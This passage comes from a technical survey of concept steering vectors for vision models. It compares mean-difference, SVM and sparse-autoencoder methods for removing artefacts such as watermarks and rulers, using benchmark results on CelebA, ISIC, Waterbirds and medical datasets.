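The confounding term may explain these results. It is zero for counterfactual pairs but large for attributes linked to sex, such as moustaches. The mean differences for these attributes would all contain the shift for "male", which would explain both their similarity and the damage to a head that predicts sex. A linear discriminant would contain less of this shift because the comparison faces include many men without moustaches, and an SVM may make a similar adjustment.

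Zaigrajew and colleagues did not test this interpretation. Their own explanation is that classifiers such as the SVM separate concepts well in complex data but risk overfitting to redundant features in simpler data.

Their experiments with different numbers of examples fit this interpretation. On CelebA, methods based on averages stopped improving at about 300 images per set, while the SVM and logistic regression continued to produce more distinct vectors up to the limit of 500. Adding faces gives a classifier more exceptions to learn from but leaves the frequency gap unchanged. Delzer and Bender avoid this kind of mixing by taking all the examples for a vector from one class. Computing the moustache vector from men only would test the explanation directly, because if it is right, the mean difference should do much less damage.

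There are also reasons for doubt. The benchmark's SVM is trained on 1,000 images with 768 numbers each, so it can fit accidental differences between the sets. In an extreme case, with 100 images per concept, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. Their experiment with false positives suggests that filter vectors still absorb many correlated features.

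Some of the damage from the mean difference may also come from setting the projection to zero instead of to its average for clean faces. The benchmark does not separate this effect from the loss of useful information.

The interpretation also doesn't explain AurA, which examines each number in the activation separately and so cannot adjust for correlated features. AurA's vectors are as similar to each other as the mean differences are, yet it does less than a point of damage on faces. Its weights are never negative, which alone makes its vectors more alike. It also ignores every number that tends to fall when the concept is present, so the projection may leave enough information about sex for the head to use.

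### Low damage without removal

The main weakness of these comparisons is that collateral damage doesn't show whether the projection removed the concept. Measuring removal would require images of the same face with and without a moustache, or the same lesion with and without a ruler, and these collections have no such pairs. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore measure removal only on synthetic data.

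A random direction would do very well on most of the benchmark's measures for natural images, because a vector that removes nothing causes no damage. Among 39 random vectors with 768 numbers each, the average maximum similarity would be about 0.08, lower than the SVM's 0.17 on CelebA. Robustness would be close to 1 and damage probably close to 0. The only sign of the problem would be an AUC near 0.5.

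The ISIC test gave a similar result. With SigLIP-2, LAT did the least average damage of the linear methods, at 1.27 points, but its AUC for detecting the artefacts was 0.49. On CelebA with DINOv2, a version of AurA based on a sparse autoencoder did only 0.01 points of damage, but its maximum similarity was 1.00, meaning that its vector for each concept was practically identical to the vector for some other concept.

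A high AUC shows that a vector is not random, but it does not show that the vector removes the concept. In the watermark test, where removal could also be measured, the SVM detected the watermark well and caused no measurable damage, but it recovered less accuracy than the mean difference. On CelebA, the SVM's 0.02 points of damage could mean that it removes moustaches precisely or that it barely removes them. The mean difference's 15.3 points of damage are stronger evidence, because they show that this edit harms the classifier, whatever the cause.

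The evidence on removal is less favourable to filter vectors. In Pahde and colleagues' timestamp tests, the pattern vector restored more accuracy than the best filter vector. However, those tests used fine-tuning instead of projection, and the artificial timestamps lacked the natural correlations of rulers and hair.

Erogullari and colleagues measured both removal and damage on CelebA by adding artefacts to the photographs. They put a timestamp on 40% of the blond faces and 0.5% of the others, and trained a VGG16 to recognise blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the stamped faces and 10% of the unstamped ones. At these rates, about 93% of the stamped faces are blond, compared with about 10% of the rest. The mean difference between stamped and unstamped faces, taken over the whole dataset, would therefore include most of the shift for blond hair and some of the shift for the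 box.

Projecting out the timestamp's pattern vector, with centring on clean images, improved accuracy only slightly when every test face had a timestamp, and significantly reduced accuracy on clean faces. The projection therefore left too much of the timestamp in place while removing information the classifier needed. The experiment did not include an SVM, so it is unclear whether a filter vector would have removed more of the timestamp or only done less harm.

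## Sparse autoencoders and other learned dictionaries

A learned dictionary might have separate entries for features such as timestamps and blond hair, so a user could select the timestamp entry and leave out the one for blond hair. Because the dictionary is learned from a large collection of unlabelled images, the entries could be separate even if timestamps and blond hair occur together in the user's own examples.

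The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It applies the linear representation hypothesis by estimating both the directions and their weights.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

The SAEs that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained for their benchmark work in three steps:

1. The encoder gives every dictionary entry a score, z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc). Each row of the matrix W_enc detects one entry, b and b_enc are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero.
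2. The SAE keeps the 64 largest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by the direction of its entry and adds the results, ĥ = W_dec z. Each column of W_dec is one direction.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to the original activation h. It uses no labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained one SAE for each backbone on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. Each dictionary has 24,576 entries, 32 times as many as the 768 numbers in an activation.

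Suppose that a dictionary for the first bird example has three entries: the watermark (1, 0), webbed feet (0, 1) and a sandy beach (0.6, −0.8). Each score is the dot product of the activation and the entry's direction. A watermarked waterbird with the activation (4, 3) then scores 4, 3 and 0, and decoding gives 4(1, 0) + 3(0, 1) = (4, 3). To remove the watermark, the user subtracts only its entry,

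h′ = h − z_w d_w,

where z_w is the watermark's score and d_w its direction. This leaves (0, 3), the activation of a clean waterbird. A waterbird that was clean to begin with has a watermark score of 0, so the edit doesn't change it.

The benchmark combines the selected entries into a single vector and projects that vector out of every activation, as it does for the linear methods. Its results therefore do not show how well switching off a single entry would work.

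### When the watermark has no entry of its own

Training does not guarantee an entry for the watermark alone. If the watermark and webbed feet always appeared together in the SAE's training images, the single entry (0.8, 0.6) with a score of 5 would reproduce (4, 3) exactly. Separate entries would take up two of the 64 places for the same result, so the limit on active entries favours the combined one. A broad collection of images reduces this risk for a stock-photo mark, which appears on pictures of all kinds. It helps less with moustaches and neckties, which appear mostly on men in most collections.

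Training also minimises the average error, so an artefact that appears in very few images has little influence on the dictionary. CLIP learned from captions, so a watermark containing the word "husky" may activate the same dictionary entry as an actual husky.

The benchmark reports how much of the variation in the activations each SAE reproduces:

| Images | CLIP (%) | SigLIP-2 (%) | DINOv2 (%) |
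|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 91 | 92 | 80 |
| Celebrity faces | 89 | 91 | 85 |
| Skin lesions | 86 | 89 | 69–70 |
| Watermark test, clean | 92 | 93 | – |
| Watermark test, with watermark | 87 | 91 | – |

The DINOv2 dictionary misses about 30% of the variation in the skin-lesion pictures, which differ greatly from web images. In the watermark test, the CLIP dictionary misses 8% of the variation in clean pictures and 13% in watermarked ones, so part of the watermark's signal probably lies outside the dictionary.

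### From dictionary entries to a steering vector

The simplest way to get a vector is to take the mean difference of the scores and decode it. Since the decoder is linear, the result equals the average reconstruction of the images with the concept minus that of the images without it. If e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, this is

v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) − (ē⁺ − ē⁻),

where ē⁺ and ē⁻ are the average errors of the two sets. A perfect SAE would therefore return the ordinary mean difference, including its confounding term. Separate entries for the watermark and the feet make no difference to the vector if the user decodes them together.

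The decoded median difference discards many entries because most are inactive in most images. An entry that is active in fewer than half of the images in each set has a median of zero in both, so the difference is zero.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also test logistic regression on the scores, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and three other methods of selecting or weighting entries.

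Sparse activation steering (SAS), from research on language models, keeps entries that are active in more than a threshold share of the images. It excludes entries active in both sets, on the assumption that they represent context, and decodes the mean difference of the rest. Cross-validation selects the threshold, between 30% and 100%, whose vector best detects the concept.

This filter suits counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the watermark. It is less reliable with confounded examples. Suppose an SAE has separate entries for webbed feet and the watermark in the earlier example, where the watermark appears on 80% of the web-footed birds and 20% of the others. A threshold between 30% and 80% keeps both entries, and a higher one keeps only the feet. Cross-validation would choose the higher threshold, because the feet alone give an AUC of 0.92 and the two together give 0.90. But if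 the watermark's signal were half as strong, keeping it would raise the AUC to 0.93, so the watermark would pass the filter.

Select-and-Project TopK (S&PTopK) chooses 16 entries, either by their weights in a logistic regression or by a separate ranking method, and fits a second logistic regression to only those entries. It then sums their encoder rows, rather than their decoder columns, weighted by the new coefficients. An encoder row is the direction used to detect an entry, and a decoder column is the direction the entry adds to an activation, so the two differ much as a filter vector differs from a pattern vector.

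SAE-AurA applies AurA's rule to the scores, then uses either the encoder or the decoder to convert the resulting weights into a vector. For an entry that is either off or active at one fixed strength, the AUC is 0.5 + (p − q)/2, where p and q are the shares of images that activate it in the two sets. The weight, 2(AUC − 0.5), is then p − q, so the weight of such a watermark entry equals the difference in how often it activates in the two sets.

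### Results on watermarks

The benchmark's watermark test prints "husky" on pictures of cats and "church" on pictures of goldfish. These watermarks lower CLIP's accuracy by 42 and 24 points, respectively, and SigLIP-2's by 16 and 12, but have no effect on DINOv2. The table shows the steering disparity, the share of the lost accuracy still missing after projection. A value of 0 means full recovery, 1 means none, and more than 1 means projection made accuracy worse. The vectors come from counterfactual pairs of all ten classes in the test.

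| Vector | CLIP, cats | CLIP, goldfish | SigLIP-2, cats | SigLIP-2, goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Mean difference, SAE | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Median difference | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Median difference, SAE | 1.3 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression, SAE | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
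| AurA | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| SAE-AurA | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| SAS | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| S&PTopK | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

In 15 of the 16 direct comparisons, the SAE version recovered less accuracy than the same method on the original activations. Some of the differences are tiny, and each class has only 50 test pictures, so the result on a single goldfish picture changes the disparity by about 0.08 for CLIP and 0.17 for SigLIP-2. But the decoded mean difference did worse in all four columns, as we would expect if the reconstruction error contains part of the watermark's shift.

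On CLIP, SAS did much better than the decoded mean difference, although the two differ only in the filter. It also did consistently well when the examples changed. With pairs from the affected class only, it left 0.05 of the loss on cats and none on goldfish. With unpaired pictures from all ten classes, it left 0.16 and 0.05, compared with 0.36 and 0.15 for the ordinary mean difference. On SigLIP-2, its results varied widely between random seeds: it left 0.32 ± 0.28 of the loss on cats and 0.49 ± 0.36 on goldfish (± two standard errors).

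S&PTopK left 60–75% of the loss, even though its vectors detected the watermark with an AUC of 0.99. Its use of encoder rows could explain this, since subtracting a direction that detects a watermark well may not remove much of the watermark's effect.

None of these vectors came from confounded examples. In the unpaired version, the watermarked and clean pictures still came from the same ten classes. The test therefore measures how well the methods remove a known watermark, but not whether an SAE would keep a watermark out of a vector for webbed feet.

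### Results on natural images

The celebrity faces are a partial test of separation, because their attributes often occur together. The first two columns of numbers are for CLIP, and damage is in percentage points.

| Vector | AUC | Maximum similarity | Damage, CLIP | Damage, DINOv2 | Damage, SigLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.77 | 17.6 | 15.3 | 11.3 |
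| Mean difference, SAE | 0.85 | 0.78 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 10.4 |
| Median difference, SAE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 2.74 | 7.42 | 12.1 |
| Logistic regression, SAE | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| SAS | 0.80 | 0.61 | 5.69 | 3.70 | 5.70 |
| S&PTopK | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| SAE-AurA | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Decoding the mean difference changed almost nothing here. The SAEs reconstruct faces equally well with and without the attributes, so their reconstruction errors may largely cancel and leave the ordinary mean difference. SAS did less damage than the mean difference but far more than the SVM. Its filter drops only entries that are common in both sets of faces. An entry for maleness would often be common only among the faces with a moustache, so the filter would often keep it.

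S&PTopK did the least damage on CLIP and SigLIP-2, and its vectors were the most distinct from each other on both. On the skin lesions, it averaged 0.72 points of damage with DINOv2, 1.95 with CLIP and 0.62 with SigLIP-2. These averages were lower than the SVM's on every backbone, although the error ranges overlap.

However, S&PTopK detected the concepts less reliably than the SVM. With CLIP, its AUC was 0.80 on faces and 0.74 on skin lesions, compared with 0.90 on both for the SVM. It also removed little of the watermark in the test where removal was measurable. Its vectors may therefore do little damage partly because they remove little of anything.

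On the animals with unfamiliar backgrounds, S&PTopK raised accuracy by 1.1 points and SAS by 0.24, while the SVM raised it by 1.9. Logistic regression raised accuracy slightly more with the SAE than without it (2.1 points versus 1.6). AurA and the mean difference raised it less with the SAE than without it, and the decoded median difference lowered it by 0.56 points.

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that SAE methods need to filter out noisy entries to be useful. They think S&PTopK and SAE-AurA are justifiable for data with many entangled concepts, but that the extra training is unnecessary for simpler tasks such as the watermark test.

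### Nearly identical vectors with almost no damage

The case for SAE-AurA is weaker than its damage scores suggest, because its DINOv2 vectors for faces had an average maximum similarity of 1.00. Two unit vectors whose similarity rounds to 1.00 are at most 0.1 apart. Projecting out one attribute's vector therefore removes nearly the same thing as projecting out some other attribute's vector, so the edit can't be specific to either.

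The vectors still detected their attributes with an average AUC of 0.81. Both results are possible if the vectors share a large component that hardly varies between images. This component adds about the same amount to every image's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking that the AUC measures, and detection depends on the small remaining differences between the vectors. Projection would remove mostly the shared component. If the head barely uses that component, accuracy would stay the same and the attribute would remain in the activation.

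Two other results fit this explanation. The vectors had almost reached their final direction with only 10 example images, which suggests that the choice of examples hardly matters. After projection along the most disruptive other vector, detection AUC fell to 62% of its original value, which is about chance. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not test the explanation directly. SAE-AurA's similarity was lower on CLIP and SigLIP-2, at 0.94 and 0.92, but still higher than the mean difference's.

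### Learning separate directions for detection and editing

An SAE learns directions that reconstruct activations, whether or not the classifier uses those directions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) presents an unsupervised method that also takes the classifier's predictions into account. For each concept, it learns a "decoding" direction w, which detects the concept, and an "encoding" direction s, along which the network represents it. The terms are reversed for an SAE, whose encoder detects concepts.

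The method analyses the activations of small patches of an image. In its simplest form, a patch's activation is

x = αs + βd,

where α is the strength of the concept and d is a direction for everything unrelated to it. If w·s = 1 and w·d = 0, the product z = w·x equals α. The encoding direction then follows from

s = Cov(x, z) / Var(z).

This formula is the same as the pattern vector's, except that the detector's output replaces a human label. A user who has both directions could measure a watermark with one and subtract it along the other, as LEACE does.

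To find the detectors, the method groups patches from unlabelled images by the direction of their activations and favours solutions in which each patch belongs to few groups. The training objective also links the detectors to the classifier, so that the classifier's prediction should be uncertain when the detectors' outputs for an activation are uncertain. This favours directions that influence predictions, which would include the direction of an artefact that the classifier relies on.

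Doumanoglou and colleagues learned 512 pairs for a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes. For 86% of the patches, at least one detector responded. An average of 1.28 detectors responded to each patch, compared with about 10 for PCA. Of the patches a detector responded to, 81% contained its concept, but it responded to only about 20% of all the patches that contained the concept. This low recall would be a serious limitation for an edit that has to find every watermark.

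Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the encoding directions by altering images to increase a detector's output and recording how the activations moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement. They consider this sufficient, but removing a watermark requires better alignment. If the watermark's shift had a similarity of 0.7 to the encoding direction, projecting out that direction would leave 71% of the shift's length.

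The formula for s also has the pattern vector's weakness. If a watermark usually appears with webbed feet in the unlabelled images, s will partly represent the watermark. Doumanoglou and colleagues use their pairs to correct a classifier's flawed behaviour, but only in what they call a toy setting.

### Removing dictionary entries from the images

A dictionary can also describe the images themselves. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, represent an image x as a weighted sum of small image patterns d_j, such as pen strokes. Their method, DictXAI, finds the weights α_j that minimise

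½‖Σα_j d_j − x‖² + λΣ|α_j|,

where the second term keeps most weights at zero. It adds whatever the patterns miss as a remainder, so that the sum reproduces the image exactly. Standard explanation methods can then divide a classifier's score among the patterns instead of the pixels. The dictionary does not depend on any network's activations, so the same one works for different classifiers.

Schnake and colleagues tested it on watermarks using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added one of three marks to every training picture of a 6: a horizontal stripe in a fixed place, a dotted line in varying places, or a small signature in the corner. They trained five small networks on the marked pictures and learned a dictionary from the same pictures. They ranked the dictionary's patterns by how much of their influence on the prediction fell on the watermark, subtracted the highest-ranked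 patterns from the training pictures, and retrained the networks. In the test pictures, the watermark appeared equally often on every digit.

| Watermark | Patterns removed at best accuracy (%) | Pixels removed at best accuracy (%) | Accuracy below a network trained on clean pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 2.8 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Dotted line | 5.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Signature | 1.0 | 5.7 | 0.2 |

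The second column of numbers is for layer-wise relevance propagation, which ranks individual pixels, and the last is for DictXAI. Methods based on fixed mathematical patterns, such as waves and wavelets, did not improve on the original network for the stripe and the dotted line, and they visibly distorted the digits.

The dictionary separated the watermark from the digit even though every 6 had a watermark and no other digit did. This is probably because no single stroke appears in every 6 and other digits share many of the strokes, so a pattern combining a 6 with the watermark would fit few pictures well. If so, a watermark could be hard to separate from a concept that always looks the same.

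This experiment changes the training data instead of steering the classifier, and its conditions were favourable. The method used an exact mask of the watermark's pixels. The accuracies are the best test-set results from a range of removal amounts. A mark drawn on a plain digit is also close to a sum of two patterns, unlike an opaque logo on a photograph.

### How much labelling a dictionary saves

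These dictionaries are all learned from unlabelled images, but someone still has to identify the entry for the watermark. The benchmark's SAE methods choose their entries using the same labelled examples as the linear methods. Schnake and colleagues used the mask to identify the entry. Doumanoglou and colleagues named their directions using 63,000 images annotated with 1,197 concepts, so an artefact missing from those annotations would get no name or the wrong one.

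A dictionary can be more useful than a linear method when nobody suspects a watermark. A linear method needs examples of a concept to produce a vector, but a dictionary user can look through the images that most strongly activate an entry and notice that they all have a logo. The user could then leave that entry out of a vector for webbed feet without collecting new photographs. The benchmark does not test manual selection, since all its methods choose entries automatically.

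The main drawback is that any fault in the dictionary carries over to the vectors. On faces, logistic regression detected attributes less well from the SAE's scores than from the original activations with all three backbones. S&PTopK did more damage with DINOv2 than with the other two backbones, and Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's weaker SAE may be the reason. The SVM, which does not use a dictionary, did less damage with DINOv2 than with the other two backbones.

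## Choosing examples and separating correlated vectors

The mean difference includes an artefact only to the extent that the artefact is more common in one set of examples than in the other. A user can therefore prevent much of the confusion before steering by choosing the examples more carefully or by correcting the computed vectors. Both defences require prior knowledge or labels from the user.

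### Taking both sets from one class

Suppose a user wants a vector for a watermark that appears mostly on waterbirds. Delzer and Bender recommend taking all the examples, with and without the watermark, from a single class. If both sets are representative of that class, the features that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds are equally common in both and cancel out. The advice applies to both filter and pattern vectors. They warn that a pattern vector computed from examples of several classes would mix the artefact with the features that define the class.

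Zaigrajew and colleagues ran into this problem with Waterbirds, a dataset whose makers replaced the backgrounds of bird photographs with land or water. They wanted vectors for the backgrounds, but in preliminary experiments random sampling produced vectors aligned with the bird. The number of training pictures of each kind suggests why:

| Examples | Pictures on water | Waterbirds among them | Pictures on land | Waterbirds among them | Gap (points) |
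|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 1,241 | 1,057 (85%) | 3,554 | 56 (2%) | 84 |
| Landbirds only | 184 | 0 (0%) | 3,498 | 0 (0%) | 0 |
| Waterbirds only | 1,057 | 1,057 (100%) | 56 | 56 (100%) | 0 |

The mean difference for "water" contains 84% of the shift from landbird to waterbird when images are sampled at random, and none of it when they all come from one class. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore computed the "land" vector from landbirds and the "water" vector from waterbirds.

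This defence requires class labels, which a training set normally has, and artefact labels for the pictures in one class. It is harder to apply to a wanted concept. A user who wants a vector for webbed feet can't compare waterbirds with and without them. The user has to match the sets on the watermark instead, and so must know about the watermark and label it.

In the earlier example, the watermark appeared on 80% of the pictures with webbed feet and 20% of the others. With 100 pictures in each set, the user could keep only 20 watermarked and 20 clean pictures from each. The user could also compute one mean difference from the watermarked pictures and another from the clean ones, then average the two. Both procedures give the correct direction on average, but the second has less random error because it uses every picture.

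### When a combination is rare

With matching, the rarest combination limits how many examples can be used. Only 56 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so the balanced sets for the "water" vector can have at most 56 pictures each, while Zaigrajew and colleagues normally use 500. The limit for the "land" vector is 184.

A rough calculation shows the size of this problem. Suppose that an activation has 768 numbers, which vary independently with the same standard deviation. Suppose also that the background and the bird each shift the activation by five standard deviations, in perpendicular directions. The table shows the effect of projection along the mean difference under these assumptions.

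| Examples | Pictures per set | Background shift left (%) | Bird signal lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | 500 | 67 | 38 |
| Landbirds only | 184 | 50 | under 0.1 |
| Waterbirds only | 56 | 72 | under 0.1 |

With 56 pictures per set, the matched vector is slightly further from the correct direction (46 degrees) than the random one (42 degrees). But its error is spread over hundreds of directions, so hardly any of it lies along the bird direction. Matching therefore keeps the projection from removing too much of the bird, though the sample is so small that the projection still removes too little of the confounder. Real activations vary less evenly than assumed here, so the actual figures would differ.

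Delzer and Bender had even less data. In the symmetric version of their watermarked faces, each class had only eight training pictures with the rarer form of the watermark. In the asymmetric version, one class had 200 pictures with each form, so a vector computed from that class would have drawn on far more examples. They treated the choice of class as a setting to tune. If no class contains pictures both with and without the artefact, the method cannot isolate it.

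Waterbirds also offers a partial test of whether the frequency gap caused the mean difference's damage on faces. Zaigrajew and colleagues' results for the two background vectors, each computed from a single class, fit that explanation:

| Backbone | Vector | AUC, land | AUC, water | Damage, land (points) | Damage, water (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | SVM | 0.98 | 0.98 | 5.63 | 4.73 |
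| CLIP | Mean difference | 0.96 | 0.94 | 3.38 | 1.93 |
| DINOv2 | SVM | 0.97 | 0.94 | 2.55 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2 | Mean difference | 0.92 | 0.84 | 4.52 | 1.69 |
| SigLIP-2 | SVM | 0.99 | 0.98 | 11.6 | 2.52 |
| SigLIP-2 | Mean difference | 0.97 | 0.97 | 6.73 | 2.42 |

On faces, the mean difference caused a drop of 11 to 18 points and the SVM a drop of less than one. Here the mean difference does less damage than the SVM in four of the six comparisons. This evidence is weak because it covers only two concepts, has no error ranges, and comes from a dataset that Zaigrajew and colleagues themselves consider low in quality. "Damage" is also an awkward measure here because a picture without land has water, so removing the background direction is supposed to change that picture too.

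### What matching leaves in place

Sampling from one class removes only the differences in the feature that defines the class. In Erogullari and colleagues' experiment with blond hair, the stamped faces were also more likely to have a white box. If the user took only blond faces, the stamped and unstamped groups would no longer differ in hair colour, but the shares with a white box would still differ by 40 points. The user would have to know about the box and match on that as well, and each extra feature divides the pictures into smaller groups.

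A vector from one class may also work less well on others. Zaigrajew and colleagues' watermark test included vectors computed from counterfactual pairs of the affected class alone and from pairs of all ten classes. With the SVM, 8–57% of the lost accuracy was still missing after projection when the pairs came from the affected class, and 39–83% when they came from all ten. The choice hardly mattered for the mean difference (8–41% and 11–40%). Class content cancels within counterfactual pairs in both cases, so confounding can't explain why the SVM did better with the affected class alone. One possibility is that the watermark shifts the activations of different classes in somewhat different directions, so a vector computed from one class works best on that class.

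### Pushing correlated vectors apart

When the data contain too few exceptions for matching, a user can still adjust the vectors. Erogullari and colleagues, whose "necktie" vector also added moustaches and eyeglasses to faces, propose doing this after computing the vectors in the usual way. Their method adjusts the vectors for all the concepts together, using a loss that penalises vectors for not being perpendicular while keeping each one faithful to its own concept. In a simple form, such a loss is

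L = Σᵢ Lᵢ(vᵢ) + β Σᵢ≠ⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ)²,

where Lᵢ measures how poorly the vector vᵢ fits the labels for concept i, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They tested the method on CelebA and FunnyBirds with VGG16 and ResNet18. They report that the adjusted vectors could add a concept to a picture in isolation, and could suppress a shortcut with less effect on correlated concepts than the original vectors had.

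The earlier example shows how much such a penalty can help. The mean difference for webbed feet was 50 degrees from the correct direction and the one for the watermark was 17 degrees off, which left the two vectors only 23 degrees apart. Turning both away from each other by the same amount until they are perpendicular leaves the vector for the feet only 17 degrees off. The vector for the watermark is still 17 degrees off, but on the other side of the correct direction. The penalty controls only the angle between the two vectors, so the direction of the pair as a whole depends on the other term of the loss.

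A trustworthy vector for one of the two concepts would settle the matter. If counterfactual pairs give the watermark's direction as (0, 1), the user can hold it fixed and subtract its component from the mean difference for the feet:

(1, 1.2) − 1.2(0, 1) = (1, 0).

This is the correct direction, and we can calculate it without pictures that break the correlation. But the calculation works only because the feet and the watermark shift the activation in perpendicular directions.

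Many concepts are not independent in this way. A goatee is a kind of beard, so a vector that adds a goatee should also make a face look more bearded. If the correct directions for two related concepts are 60 degrees apart, making them perpendicular by rotating both equally moves each one 15 degrees from its correct direction. Projection along either vector then leaves 26% of the shift it was meant to remove.

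The two Waterbirds backgrounds, land and water, are an extreme case because every picture has one or the other, so they are really one feature. Most methods correctly gave them strongly opposed vectors. With CLIP, the mean differences had a similarity of −0.76, and projecting out "land" lowered the AUC for "water" from 0.94 to about 0.78. AurA's weights are never negative, so its two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a similarity of 0.04. Projecting out its "land" vector left the AUC for "water" at about 0.95, so the background was as easy to detect as before.

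Perpendicular vectors always have perfect cross-concept robustness, even when they point in the wrong directions, so this score cannot show whether an adjusted vector is correct. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that measures of the vectors alone did not predict how well steering worked. Testing an adjusted vector requires counterfactual pairs or some other direct measure of what the edit removes.

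Separating vectors also requires more labels than finding a single vector. The penalty can separate webbed feet from a watermark only if the user has labelled both. It therefore cannot separate a confounder that nobody has noticed, such as a photographer's signature, which CelebA's labels do not cover.

### Finding more artefact images with a first vector

Labelling an artefact throughout a large medical dataset takes experts a long time. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use a rough first vector to reduce the work:

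1. They collect a few images with the artefact, usually by grouping images or neurons according to how the classifier uses them and looking for unusual groups.
2. They compute a vector v from these images and score every other image by s = v·h, its activation's component along the vector.
3. People inspect the highest-scoring images that have no artefact label and correct the labels.
4. They compute the vector again from the corrected labels and repeat the process.

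The first bird example shows why this can correct a confounded vector. Watermarked waterbirds and clean landbirds gave the vector (0.8, 0.6). Along this vector, watermarked waterbirds score 5, watermarked landbirds 3.2, clean waterbirds 1.8 and clean landbirds 0. After the watermarked waterbirds, a reviewer working down the list reaches the watermarked landbirds, exceptions that the first set lacked. If the reviewer adds them to the watermarked set and the clean waterbirds to the other, with equal numbers of each kind, the mean difference becomes (4, 0), the watermark's direction. The reviewer can find such exceptions only if they exist and the reviewer goes far enough down the list.

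Pahde and colleagues applied their methods to four medical tasks. They inserted an artefact into images or recordings of only one class in each dataset, and the three image datasets also had artefacts of their own.

| Task | Artefacts already present | Artefact inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma in skin photographs | Plasters, rulers, skin markings | Black circle, as from a microscope |
| Abnormalities in images of the digestive tract | Insertion tubes | Timestamp |
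| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | Pacemakers | Increased brightness |
| Heart disease in electrocardiograms | – | Static noise in one lead |

SVM vectors were used to find the images because the task at this stage is detection. They generally ranked the artefact images better than the best single neuron for each artefact did. Vectors from layers near the output found pacemakers, but those from early layers failed. For both rulers and pacemakers, the highest-scoring images in the supposedly artefact-free group contained the artefact, so the labels were incomplete.

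If annotators miss watermarks at random, some watermarked pictures end up in the clean set, which shortens the mean difference vector but does not change its direction. If they miss watermarks mostly in one class, the two sets also differ in class content, and the vector shifts towards that difference.

The vector can also show where the artefact is. Multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in v gives products that add up to the score s. Layer-wise relevance propagation then divides these products among the pixels, and a threshold turns the resulting heat map into an outline. Middle layers were best for locating the timestamp, and earlier layers were best for the black circle. The circle's outlines overlapped poorly with its true area because the networks responded mainly to its edge. The method does not suit artefacts without a location, such as a change in brightness.

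Pahde and colleagues suggest using the outlines to cut out an artefact and paste it onto clean images, then measuring how the classifier reacts. Each clean image and its altered copy would also form a counterfactual pair, and a user could compute a better vector for editing from these pairs. However, errors in an outline would carry over into the pairs.

The user doesn't need to know about the artefact in advance, but someone has to recognise it in the first groups, where it does not always stand out. When Pahde and colleagues grouped the heat maps of melanoma images, the black circles formed a cluster, but the rulers did so only when the grouping used the relevance of neurons inside the network. The inserted timestamps were sometimes hard to find because the network relied on them so heavily that they no longer looked unusual. An unusual group may also reflect valid but rarely used medical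 evidence, so a domain expert has to decide what counts as an artefact.

Grouping can also pick out a different feature from the one researchers are looking for. Delzer and Bender were looking for the colour cast of different hospitals in pictures of cancer tissue, but a few pictures with a black bar across them stood out more. In their sample, the bar happened to appear in only one class. When they looked for gender in photographs of blond and dark-haired people, the pictures often grouped by background colour. Both the bar and the background colour were potential confounders.

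### Vectors from text

With CLIP, a user can compute a concept vector from text descriptions, without example images or labels. Its text network produces activations in the same space as the image activations, and training makes each picture's activation similar to its caption's. The user can subtract the text activation for "a photo of a bird" from the one for "a photo of a bird with webbed feet" and use the difference as the concept vector. This does not work directly with DINOv2, which has no text network.

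A signature in the user's own photographs can't affect a text vector, but a confounder in CLIP's training data might. If web pictures with "webbed feet" in the caption carry a stock-photo mark more often than other bird pictures, training favours a text activation that includes some of the shift that the mark causes. The user usually can't inspect or resample those web pictures. A text vector meant to remove a watermark has a different weakness, because captions describe what a picture shows and may seldom mention a watermark.

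Printed words are a more specific risk, since the text "husky" could correspond to both the dog and the written word. The watermark test is indirect evidence of this, because printed words misled CLIP but not DINOv2. Zaigrajew and colleagues had made the heads more sensitive to watermarks by training them on pictures with the correct class name printed on them, which partly explains how much the words misled CLIP. But the DINOv2 head had the same training, which suggests that the difference comes from the backbones.

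Their benchmark computes all its vectors from images, so it does not test text vectors directly. The same counterfactual pairs could be used to test them. If printing "husky" on a picture of a cat raised the picture's score along the text vector for the dog, that vector would not separate the written word from the animal.
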